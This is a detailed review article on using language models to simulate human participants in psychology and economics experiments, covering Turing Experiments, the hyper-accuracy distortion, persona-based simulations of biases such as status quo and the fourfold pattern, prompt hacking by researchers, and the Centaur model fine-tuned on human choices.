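# Language models as simulated participants in heuristics and biases experiments

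## The experiments, and how a model is made to play many participants

A simulated participant is a language model that answers an experiment's questions as a human participant would. Since 2022, researchers have run well-known psychology and economics studies on simulated participants and compared the results with those from people. Much of the interest is in heuristics and biases, a research programme that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people judge probabilities and quantities using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but sometimes lead to large errors in a predictable direction.

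Anchoring is one of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) tested another error, framing, by describing a disease that would kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When a second group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

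A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. It generates text by drawing a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues a passage roughly as similar passages tend to continue. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions and give helpful, accurate answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) observe in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that this goal differs from reproducing what people do, including their errors.

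A researcher can ask a model an anchoring question and treat the reply as the model's own, to study the model's errors. In a simulation, the researcher instead asks the model for the replies that a sample of different people would give, including their disagreements. A model that is never influenced by an anchor when answering for itself might still write convincing replies for participants who are.

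### The Turing Experiment

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) introduced a test of simulation called a Turing Experiment. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to convince a human judge that it is a person. Passing shows little about which people, or which behaviour, the machine can imitate; one early program did surprisingly well by posing as a 13-year-old troublemaker. In a Turing Experiment, the model simulates a whole sample of participants in a particular study, and researchers compare its results with those of the human study instead of using a judge.

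A computer program takes participant details, which may include names, occupations or ages, and experimental conditions, which cover the setting and the stimuli, such as a sum of money on offer or a sentence to assess. It builds prompts from these inputs, sends them to the model and assembles the replies into a record, a text log of one simulated run with its outcome. Running the program again with other names yields a sample. The test must also be "zero-shot", meaning that neither the procedure nor the model's training data should contain data from the original study, because the model could repeat them. Aher and colleagues concede that nobody can easily enforce this on models that other people have trained on enormous amounts of text, and they think it almost certain that their models' training data included descriptions of the classic studies.

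The researchers identified each simulated participant by a title and surname. They took 500 surnames from the 2010 US census, 100 from each of five racial groups, and paired each with both "Mr." and "Ms." to make 1,000 participants. A typical prompt describes Ms. Olson being asked whether a sentence is grammatical, includes the sentence, and ends where her answer should come, so that the model supplies it.

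Where the participant has a fixed set of options, the program reads the model's probabilities directly. Let *s* be the prompt and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ the allowed completions, for example "accept" and "reject". The probability of the *i*-th choice is

*p*ᵢ = *p*(*s c*ᵢ) / *Z*, where *Z* = *p*(*s c*₁) + *p*(*s c*₂) + … + *p*(*s c*ₖ).

Here *p*(*s c*ᵢ) has to mean the probability of the completion given the prompt. Read literally, it is the joint probability of prompt and completion, which would make each term tiny, and *Z* could never approach 1. The *p*ᵢ are the same either way, because the prompt's probability cancels. Suppose the model gives 0.57 to "accept", 0.38 to "reject" and 0.05 to everything else. Then *Z* is 0.95, and the simulated participant accepts with probability 0.57/0.95, or 0.6. A single query therefore gives the proportions that repeated runs would converge on.

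The validity rate, *Z*, is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted answers. Aher and colleagues adjusted the wording of a prompt until *Z* was close to 1, and only then ran the experiment at scale. The models of the time were very sensitive to wording, and a researcher who reworded prompts until the human result appeared would be choosing the result, like a scientist who tries one analysis after another until something is significant. Adjusting prompts to raise *Z* avoids this problem because *Z* measures whether the model has understood the format, not which permitted answer it favours, so a high *Z* is also no evidence that the simulation is faithful.

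### Three studies that matched the human results

The first three experiments, on the Ultimatum Game, sentence parsing, and obedience, used five GPT models from OpenAI, from the small text-ada-001 to the most capable, text-davinci-002. The fourth concerned the accuracy of group estimates. Only the Ultimatum Game tests a departure from rational choice as economists define it, and none of the four studies is a Tversky and Kahneman problem.

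In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. The program combined 10,000 pairs of names with eleven offers, from $0 to $10. With text-davinci-002, the acceptance curve closely followed the human one. Simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The weaker models' responses hardly varied with the size of the offer. Two of these models accepted nearly every offer, while text-curie-001 rejected nearly all of them, with a validity rate of 99.4%.

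The names had a consistent effect across offers. A pair of names that raised the chance of accepting $2 also raised the chance of accepting $3, with correlations above 0.9 among the offers from $1 to $4. Titles had a large effect. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Aher and colleagues connect this gap with a "chivalry" hypothesis in the human literature, though human findings on gender in this game are not uniform. The gap is statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶), but the test uses thousands of prompts to one model, so it shows only that "Mr." and "Ms." change that model's answers. A stereotype in the training text could produce the same gap.

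Later evidence suggests that descriptions of this kind carry less information about individuals than one might hope. Binz and colleagues placed a real participant's age, gender, nationality and other details before the transcript of that person's experiment, and found almost no change in how well models predicted the person's responses. A name gives even less detail, whereas the economist John Horton gave his simulated people explicit beliefs and preferences. Aher and colleagues also wrote no new version of the Ultimatum Game, so a model that had learned the published acceptance rates could have reproduced the curve from memory.

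The second study used garden path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong parse. In "While the student read the notes … blew off the desk", readers tend to assume the student was reading the notes, which leaves "blew" without a subject. A comma after "read" removes the difficulty. The 1,000 simulated people judged 24 such sentences from earlier human research, along with the same sentences with the comma. In the main result, only text-davinci-002 reproduced the human pattern, calling the garden path versions ungrammatical much more often than the versions with the comma. In the appendix, two of the weaker models, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001, showed the same tendency by smaller margins. The human figures measured lasting misunderstanding of the sentences, not judgments of grammar, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

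To check for memorisation, Aher and colleagues wrote 24 garden path sentences of their own, with controls. The garden path effect also appeared with these sentences. However, the original set contains two classes of verb, and the class that was harder for the simulated readers in those sentences was the easier one in the new sentences. I still think this is the best of the checks on memorisation, because the new sentences were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

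The third study was Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment on obedience. An experimenter ordered participants to give a "learner", played by an actor, electric shocks at 30 levels from 15 to 450 volts. After the 300-volt shock, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to 450 volts.

This simulation needs a chain of prompts. At each level, the program describes the scene and ends with the participant's name, and the model writes what the participant does next. The program keeps the first sentence and asks the model whether the participant stopped the experiment and whether the participant gave the shock. If the participant refuses, the program adds one of the experimenter's scripted prods, such as "please continue", and tries the level again. The run ends when the participant stops the experiment or still refuses after the fourth prod.

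With text-davinci-002, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, against 65% of Milgram's. Refusals clustered around the same point as in people, but more tightly. Of the 25 simulated participants who broke off, 18 did so at 300 volts, compared with 5 of the 14 people who broke off, the rest of whom were spread up to 375 volts. The count of 25 is slightly uncertain because the model classed some doubtful sentences as stopping, including one in which the participant merely "checks with the experimenter". Free text also made it harder to design the procedure without looking at behaviour. In a pilot run, the model kept writing that the participant had ended the experiment while the program carried on, so Aher and colleagues added the question about stopping.

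Their new variant moved the scene to a study of sleepy drivers. The participant reads aloud to a driver in a simulator and, whenever she drives dangerously, presses a button that submerges her chamber in water. After 20 submersions she pulls over and honks her horn, and after 22 she falls silent. Again 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end. The wording was new, but the plot and the schedule of punishments were Milgram's, as Aher and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that had learned the outline of his study could have applied it here. No people have gone through the submersion scenario, so there is no human result to compare with the 75.

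### Hyper-accuracy

The fourth study failed, and that failure has held up better than the successes. It tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the median (middle value) of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. Aher and colleagues added the title "Mx." to make 1,500 simulated people and asked them ten general-knowledge questions, five from a human study with 52 participants and five of their own. The prompt told each person to make a best guess if unsure. Newer models were available by this time. The table gives the median answer to four of the questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. Davinci is the original GPT-3 without post-training.

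| Question | Correct | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

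Most of the people simulated with text-davinci-003 gave the exact answer to all ten questions. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion, where a distortion is any systematic difference between simulated and real participants. Writing new questions does little to prevent it, because the facts themselves are in the training text. The loss of variety is at least as damaging as the excess knowledge, because errors can't cancel out across a crowd whose members all give the same number. For example, most of text-davinci-002's participants said that a dog has 38 chromosomes, when it has 78.

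Aher and colleagues suspected post-training, because the distortion grew from davinci through the later models. They could not isolate its effect, as OpenAI had not published how the models differed. Binz and colleagues better isolated it by comparing base models with post-trained versions of the same models, using responses from 208,021 people. Post-training made the models worse at predicting human responses in almost every pairing. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Lost variety was only part of the cause. The models' single most likely answer also matched people's less often than before, which would not have happened if post-training had only made the models more certain.

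A more direct test does show the loss of variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far a model's answers stray from a distribution it has been told to follow, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For the open model OLMo-2, the error rose at every stage of training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end. Base models also sampled unreliably, so using them does not fully solve the problem. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), they make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do.

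Newer models have the same trouble with memory. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the digit span task, which asks for a list of digits in order, people recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model perfectly recalled lists of up to twenty. Telling the models to imitate a human participant changed nothing on this task, and reminding them that human memory is limited helped only a few. The main exception across the ten tasks was retelling a story, where the reminder made most models noticeably more human-like. Showing GPT-5.4 real people's answers to the same task also helped, but a Turing Experiment rules out using such data. Answers from a different memory task helped little or not at all.

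Building a limit into the procedure worked better. Wang and colleagues let the model read the material and store notes in at most four slots, roughly the capacity psychologists estimate for human working memory. The model then had to answer from the notes alone. Scores moved towards the human range, most clearly on short-term memory tasks such as digit span. The gain on factual questions about a passage varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed none.

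Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found much the same with reading tests. Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4, told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, scored 97.4%. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the six models did. When the models had to answer from four remembered facts, without the text, the gap from the pupils' average shrank from 28.7 percentage points to 12.9 for GPT-5.4 and from 28.5 to 3.1 for the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite.

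A model can score as people do while making different mistakes. Even with the four-fact limit, the difficulty of questions for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite correlated only weakly with their difficulty for pupils (0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils). In the digit span task, Wang and colleagues found that 55% of people's wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 87% for models given the reminder about human memory. Those models typically produced a complete list with a digit or two wrong in the middle. Models with four slots tended instead to reproduce the start of the list correctly and leave off the end.

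## Horton's homo silicus: simulated people with assigned beliefs and preferences

Economists usually assume that a person has certain goals and information, then work out what that person would do. The person in these models, *homo economicus*, is rational. In the first draft of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed using a language model in the same way and called it *homo silicus*. The researcher gives the model beliefs, goals and a situation, then runs it to see what it chooses, whereas a theorist would deduce the choice mathematically. That draft used GPT-3, and its experiments cost about $50. The current version, by Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), repeats the work on newer models and adds to it.

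Their central claim is that a language model is an implicit computational model of people. Its training text includes people bargaining, shopping and arguing about prices, along with much of published social science. Its developers then train it to respond to prompts roughly as a person would. The point about developers is weaker, because post-training usually made models slightly worse at predicting people in Binz and colleagues' comparison.

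Horton and colleagues disclose that Horton is an economic advisor to Anthropic, whose Claude models appear in several of the experiments. All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their code and the documentation for the software they recommend.

Horton and his coauthors regard a simulation as closer to economic theory than to evidence, although it looks like an experiment. Their example is the puzzle of why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. A theorist writes down a model, finds that it predicts no gap, adds a mechanism and tries again. A simulated job seeker might accept a lower starting wage at a large firm because it expects faster raises there, which suggests a mechanism and what data to collect. Simulation is also more flexible than a formula. The equation that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin fitted to choices about sharing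 money covers only two players, whereas a prompt can describe a third. But a theorist can trace a formal model's prediction back to an assumption, and nobody can yet do that reliably with a language model.

### Snow shovels and political labels

In 1986, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with a persona, a description in the prompt of the kind of person the model should simulate. They combined each of six political personas, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", with new prices of $16, $20, $40 and $100, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations.

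The simulated participants generally judged larger price increases less fair, and right-leaning personas were more accepting than left-leaning ones. Left-leaning personas always called the $20 price unfair or very unfair. The mix of personas determines whether the simulation reproduces the 82%, but the 1986 study includes little information about its respondents except that they lived in Toronto and Vancouver and about half were women. Horton and colleagues speculate that such a sample leaned left. Because the 1986 study doesn't include respondents' politics and its question had only one price, it can't be used to check the simulated effects of politics or of larger increases.

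In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same. On the four-point fairness scale, libertarian personas averaged 2.3 points above socialist ones, while raising the price from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by only about half a point. The political labels alone account for 80% of the variation in the ratings and the price alone for 4%, so the personas look more like six stereotypes than a sample of voters.

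To check for memorisation, Horton and colleagues ran three more sets of 2,400 simulations. For one set, they translated the question into ten languages. For the other two, GPT-4 wrote ten variations, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" versions, meant to make people with the same politics answer differently. The gap between libertarians and socialists barely changed in the variations (2.2 points) or the adversarial versions (2.4), but it fell to 1.4 in the translated versions. In the translated versions, conservatives were also indistinguishable from moderates and liberals were slightly more accepting than moderates, perhaps because the labels mean different things in other countries.

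These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4 was repeating a memorized answer about snow shovels. Horton and colleagues also raise the possibility that it had learned from other texts how people with each political label talk about markets. The checks can't rule this out, because every version keeps the labels. The adversarial test was also limited, because GPT-4 wrote the questions itself and a person might have written harder ones.

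Their broader defence is that memorisation is harmful only when it is shallow. They compare two students of game theory. One has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and can't solve the game when the payoffs change. The other has memorised the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices, and can apply it to a new game. They argue that a useful model resembles the second student. They add that models often fail to match human results that are almost certainly in their training data. In the 2023 draft, Horton asked text-davinci-003 to recall what share of people chose "left" in four of Charness and Rabin's games. It answered 16% for a game in which 52% had chosen left, and 43% for one in which everyone had.

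This is a good defence of using models to make predictions, but a weaker one of using them to confirm findings. If a model learned about a bias from the literature, its agreement with the literature is not independent evidence that people have the bias, however well the model applies what it learned.

### Status quo bias

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term status quo bias in 1988 for the tendency to choose an option more often because it is presented as the current one. In one of their questions, respondents decide how a national commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. They can allocate 70%, 60%, 50% or 30% to cars. One version describes the 60% option as keeping the present budget and the others as increases or cuts, while other versions present a different option as the current budget. The four options are the same in every version,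 so someone with a settled view should always choose the same one.

Horton and colleagues created 24 simulated participants by combining each of twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety with owning or not owning a car. Each participant answered four versions of the question, each with a different option as the status quo. A person who saw all four versions might well notice the manipulation, but the model has no memory of earlier prompts unless the researcher includes them.

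They analysed about 7,000 choices from five models with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each option *j* a score *V*ⱼ, and the probability of choosing it is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + exp(*V*₃) + exp(*V*₄)].

The score depends on the share of the budget for cars, and rises by an amount *b* if the option is the status quo. If the four options are otherwise equal, each gets 25% of choices when none is labeled the status quo. Labeling one the status quo changes its share to *e*ᵇ/(*e*ᵇ + 3). For GPT-4, *b* is 0.931 and *e*ᵇ is about 2.54, so the share rises to 2.54/5.54, or 46%. For GPT-4o, *b* is only 0.316, and the share is 31%.

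| Model | Coefficient *b* | Share choosing the status quo, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.911 | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.703 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% |

All five models have the bias, in the same direction as people. Horton and colleagues give no human coefficient for comparison, so it is unclear whether 46% is more or less bias than people show. The size of the bias differs between models, even between two from the same company. The 2023 draft also included a neutral version of the question, in which none of the participants simulated with text-davinci-003 gave cars 60%. When 60% was the status quo, it became their most common choice.

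### The fourfold pattern

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. One of its main predictions is the fourfold pattern. People tend to value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its expected value of $2.50 (the probability times the prize), and a 90% chance at less than its expected value of $22.50. With losses, their risk preferences reverse. People will pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to escape a 90% chance. The usual explanation is that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

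In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the fourfold pattern has anything to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery condition, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the mirror condition, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which here is $22.50 for certain. Valuing a mirror at anything other than its average is a mistake, yet the pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of valuing complicated things.

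The conclusion is disputed. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to confusion, because 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among participants who made no errors, median valuations followed prospect theory for lotteries and expected value for mirrors. According to a post on the blog Data Colada, confusion could create the pattern because careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance and too low for a 90% chance. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responded that the effect remains among error-free participants in means rather than medians.

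Horton and colleagues simulated both the lottery and mirror conditions with five models and 19 probabilities. Some simulated participants had no persona, and others were told they were "very bad at math", average at maths or a mathematical genius. Responses to lotteries and mirrors moved together throughout, and no model showed the fourfold pattern in lotteries alone. The weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, departed clearly from expected value. The stronger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek) mostly chose the expected value, and showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when told they were very bad at maths.

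Horton and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence for Oprea's view. They think the models probably didn't mistake mirrors for lotteries, because the stronger models' answers changed with the persona. But people who are bad at maths may also be more likely to misread the instructions, so both sides would predict that answers change with the persona.

They also say they found no robustly reported link between mathematical ability and the full pattern for the models to have learned. Oprea's paper comes close to reporting one. Participants who did badly on cognitive reflection tasks, short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, showed the pattern more strongly, and the paper cites earlier work connecting such departures with cognitive ability.

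It is also unclear whether poor maths produces the pattern in people. In Oprea's experiment, making the arithmetic easier by using four boxes instead of 100 changed little. *Decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* replicated Kahneman and Tversky's original problems and found the effects that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting only among highly numerate participants. These problems differ from Oprea's, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Still, a model given the "very bad at math" persona may portray a writer's idea of an innumerate person.

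The stronger models differ more plainly from people in their default answers. They valued lotteries at expected value, which most people do not do, even most of those who made no comprehension errors. Other prompts produce a different mismatch. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated and real respondents in four datasets, including ones from Sydney and Dhaka, and found GPT-4o more risk-averse than people in all four. Horton and colleagues accept that only human data can settle whether models mirror people.

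### Mixing personas to match a population

Models without personas simulated people poorly in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. In one game, the chooser can take $200 and give the other player $800, or leave both with nothing. Every human participant took the money, but in the other games people made different choices. Without a persona, Llama 3 70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the option with the larger total payout.

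The models did follow instructions. Horton and colleagues created an efficient persona ("You only care about the total payoff of both players"), a fair one that cared only about fairness between the players, and a selfish one that cared only about its own payoff. With few exceptions, each persona chose accordingly. The researchers then looked for the mixture of the three that came closest to the human results.

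For each persona, let *v* be the list of the shares choosing "left" in the six games, and let *v*ₕ be the same list for people. The weights *w* minimise the squared distance

‖*w*ₑ*v*ₑ + *w*f*v*f + *w*ₛ*v*ₛ − *v*ₕ‖²,

where e, f and s stand for efficient, fair and selfish, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For GPT-4o the result was 37% efficient, 10% fair and 53% selfish. In the game with the $200, efficient and selfish participants take the money, while fair ones prefer that both players get nothing. The mixture therefore predicts that about 90% will take it, compared with 100% of people.

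For the other three models, the fair persona received no weight, and the weight was split roughly evenly between the other two personas. This does not show that nobody cares about fairness, since Horton and colleagues say it is too early to infer from a better fit that people really are mixtures of these types. One of the human figures also appears to be wrong, and correcting it could shift the weights. Horton and colleagues enter 68% as the share choosing "left" in the sixth game, but the 2023 draft gives 31% for "left" and 68% for "right".

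The more important test used games that were not part of the fitting. In these games, one player either accepts a fixed division or lets the other player choose between two other divisions. For each model, Horton and colleagues drew 100 simulated participants according to the weights and compared their choices with people's. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. The square roots of these figures give a typical error of about 31 percentage points with personas and 43 without. The mixture predicts much better than models without personas, but it is still a poor guide to what people did in any one game.

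*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) explains why the personas should come from a theory. Suppose people who have $20 to share offer between $6 and $9. A persona instructed to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would fit these data perfectly but make no sense with $5 to share. The persona "You are self-interested but fair" might fit both cases. Testing the first persona on $20 offers that were held back would not expose the problem, because it would fit those too, so the test has to use a different game.

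Manning and Horton tested personas in a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious request is 20, but someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o personas that reason different numbers of steps ahead, and fitted the mixture of personas to fewer than 200 human choices from the original study. The mixture also predicted variants of the game better than GPT-4o without a persona. Personas based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes matched one variant but failed on others.

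For a larger test, they generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In a preregistered comparison, GPT-4o with the personas assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability, in the average game, as GPT-4o without them. The ratio was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against an established model of limited strategic reasoning.

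Manning and Horton fixed the personas months before the games existed, and hardly any of the games could have been in the training data. Their test is therefore much stronger evidence against simple recall than rewording a famous question would be. Because they sampled the games at random, the result holds on average across all 883,320 games in the family, but the sampling doesn't show that it holds for other decisions.

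### Prompt hacking and confounded prompts

Personas give researchers even more ways to reword prompts until they get the result they want, which Horton and colleagues call prompt hacking. They recommend repeating an experiment with many wordings that the researcher doesn't fully control, such as translations, and publishing all the code. Published code lets others rerun the prompt with small changes, but it doesn't show how many prompts the researcher discarded. In his 2023 draft, Horton doubted that preregistration would help, since a simulation might cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Preregistration is more useful when the predictions are tested against new human data, as in Manning and Horton's study.

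A prompt can also change more than the researcher intends. Horton and colleagues simulated an employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none, and imposed a minimum wage of $15 an hour in half of the scenarios. Horton had found in a field experiment that a minimum wage led employers to hire more productive workers, with little reduction in hiring. Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the average experience of the worker hired by 0.08 years (about a month). When the prompt added that the typical wage was $12, the effect rose to 0.27 years (about three months). The simulation could not test whether the minimum wage reduced hiring, because the prompt required the employer to hire someone.

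One explanation for the difference is that the model, when not told the typical wage, guesses it from the wages the applicants request. The minimum wage raises some of those requests, so it may also change the guess, in which case the experiment varies more than one thing at a time. George Gui and Olivier Toubia raised this general objection to simulated experiments in 2023. Horton and colleagues reply that a human participant would probably guess as well, so the problem is whether the result applies in other settings, and human experiments have the same problem. That is a fair reply, but a model and a person may make different guesses, and the simulation alone can't show whether they do.

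For this reason, Horton and colleagues say that findings from simulations still need to be confirmed with people. They recommend simulations mainly for trying out designs and finding hypotheses. Researchers who already have some human answers can also use prediction-powered inference, which measures the simulation's error on those answers and uses it to correct estimates from a much larger simulated sample. This correction isn't possible in a new setting where nobody has collected human answers, because there is no error to measure.

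## Centaur: a model trained on ten million human choices

Fine-tuning changes a model itself by training it further on a chosen dataset, whereas a persona changes only what the model reads. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on records of what people did in experiments. Llama 3.1 70B is an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Binz and Akata are also listed first on the 2026 study of post-training.

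The records form a dataset called Psych-101, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The researchers rewrote each experiment in plain language by hand. Each text covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose on every trial, and any feedback. In one example, the participant chooses between slot machines B and C, presses C and loses 8 points, then presses B and gets nothing. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, and they include many choices between gambles of the kind prospect theory describes.

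Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would be expensive, so Binz and colleagues froze them and added small trainable parts, called low-rank adapters, to the model's layers. Where a frozen layer turns its input *X* into *XW*, the layer with an adapter gives

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂.

Training changes only *L*₁ and *L*₂, and *α* sets how strongly they affect the layer's output. *L*₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and *L*₂ expands them back to full size, which keeps the adapter small. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, *W* holds about 67 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. Across the whole model, the adapters amount to 0.15% of Llama's parameters.

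The training error counted only the words that recorded a participant's choice, so Centaur was trained to predict what people did, not to reproduce the instructions or feedback. Binz and colleagues also tested versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-play or reasoning. None predicted people better than the original Llama, so Centaur's improvement came from the human data rather than from extra training in general.

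### How well Centaur predicts choices

Models are scored by negative log-likelihood. If a model gave probability *p* to the option a person chose, its error on that choice is −ln *p*, and its score is the average error over all choices. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. A score *s* can be converted into a typical probability, *e*⁻ˢ, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual choices. For example, a model that gave 90% to one actual choice and 40% to another has a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%.

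Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, including a version of prospect theory. They then ran tests that differed more from the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihood for each test, with the typical probability in brackets.

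| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

With new participants, Centaur outperformed the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, which could adjust to individuals because its input included each person's earlier choices. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, although psychologists usually fit them to each person separately.

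Centaur's advantage over the specialised models depends heavily on those earlier choices. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the others, and it then did only as well as the specialised models. Much of its advantage in these experiments therefore comes from information about how the particular person has been answering rather than from a better account of how people in general weigh risk or delay.

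The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in the two-step task but kept the underlying problem the same. In this task, a first choice affects which second choice the participant faces. The test with three slot machines changed the structure only modestly, because Psych-101 includes experiments with two machines and with more than three. The specialised model did badly on this test partly because its parameters came from a two-machine task.

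The logical reasoning experiment was the furthest from the training data. It used questions from the Law School Admission Test, and Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning experiments. Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but its score of 1.65 was still poor. Questions on that test normally have five possible answers, and giving each an equal probability would score 1.61. If the experiment kept that format, Centaur predicted participants' answers slightly worse than guessing would.

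Binz and colleagues report that Centaur outperformed Llama in six further experiments, though one of these gains was not statistically significant. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested them on 18 new experiments from its successor, Psych-201. Only three of the 14 predicted people's behaviour better than the study's best model without that training. All 14 did so on the experiments in Psych-101, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the study's reproduction of Centaur when its adapters were large enough. Larger models had an advantage mainly on the new experiments.

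### Simulating a participant from the start

In all these tests, the model predicts one choice at a time, and the researchers add the person's real choice to the text before the model predicts the next. In an open-loop simulation, they add the model's own choice instead. This setting corresponds to a Turing Experiment because no real person's behaviour enters the record.

Binz and colleagues ran open-loop simulations of three experiments. In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people 52.8. In the two-step task, some people repeat whichever choice was last rewarded, others work out where each first choice leads, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same variety. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulations of human behaviour, supports this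 in a different setting. Instruction tuning helped Llama most where people largely agree, while Centaur's fine-tuning kept the base model's ability to represent a wide spread of answers.

In the third experiment, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in four economic games. Centaur was 64% accurate about people and 35% accurate about the artificial agent, and human participants had also found people easier to predict. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported the 64% from this experiment as "up to 64% accuracy" across a series of experiments. A negative log-likelihood of 0.44 also happens to convert to 64%, but that is a typical probability, not a share of correct predictions.

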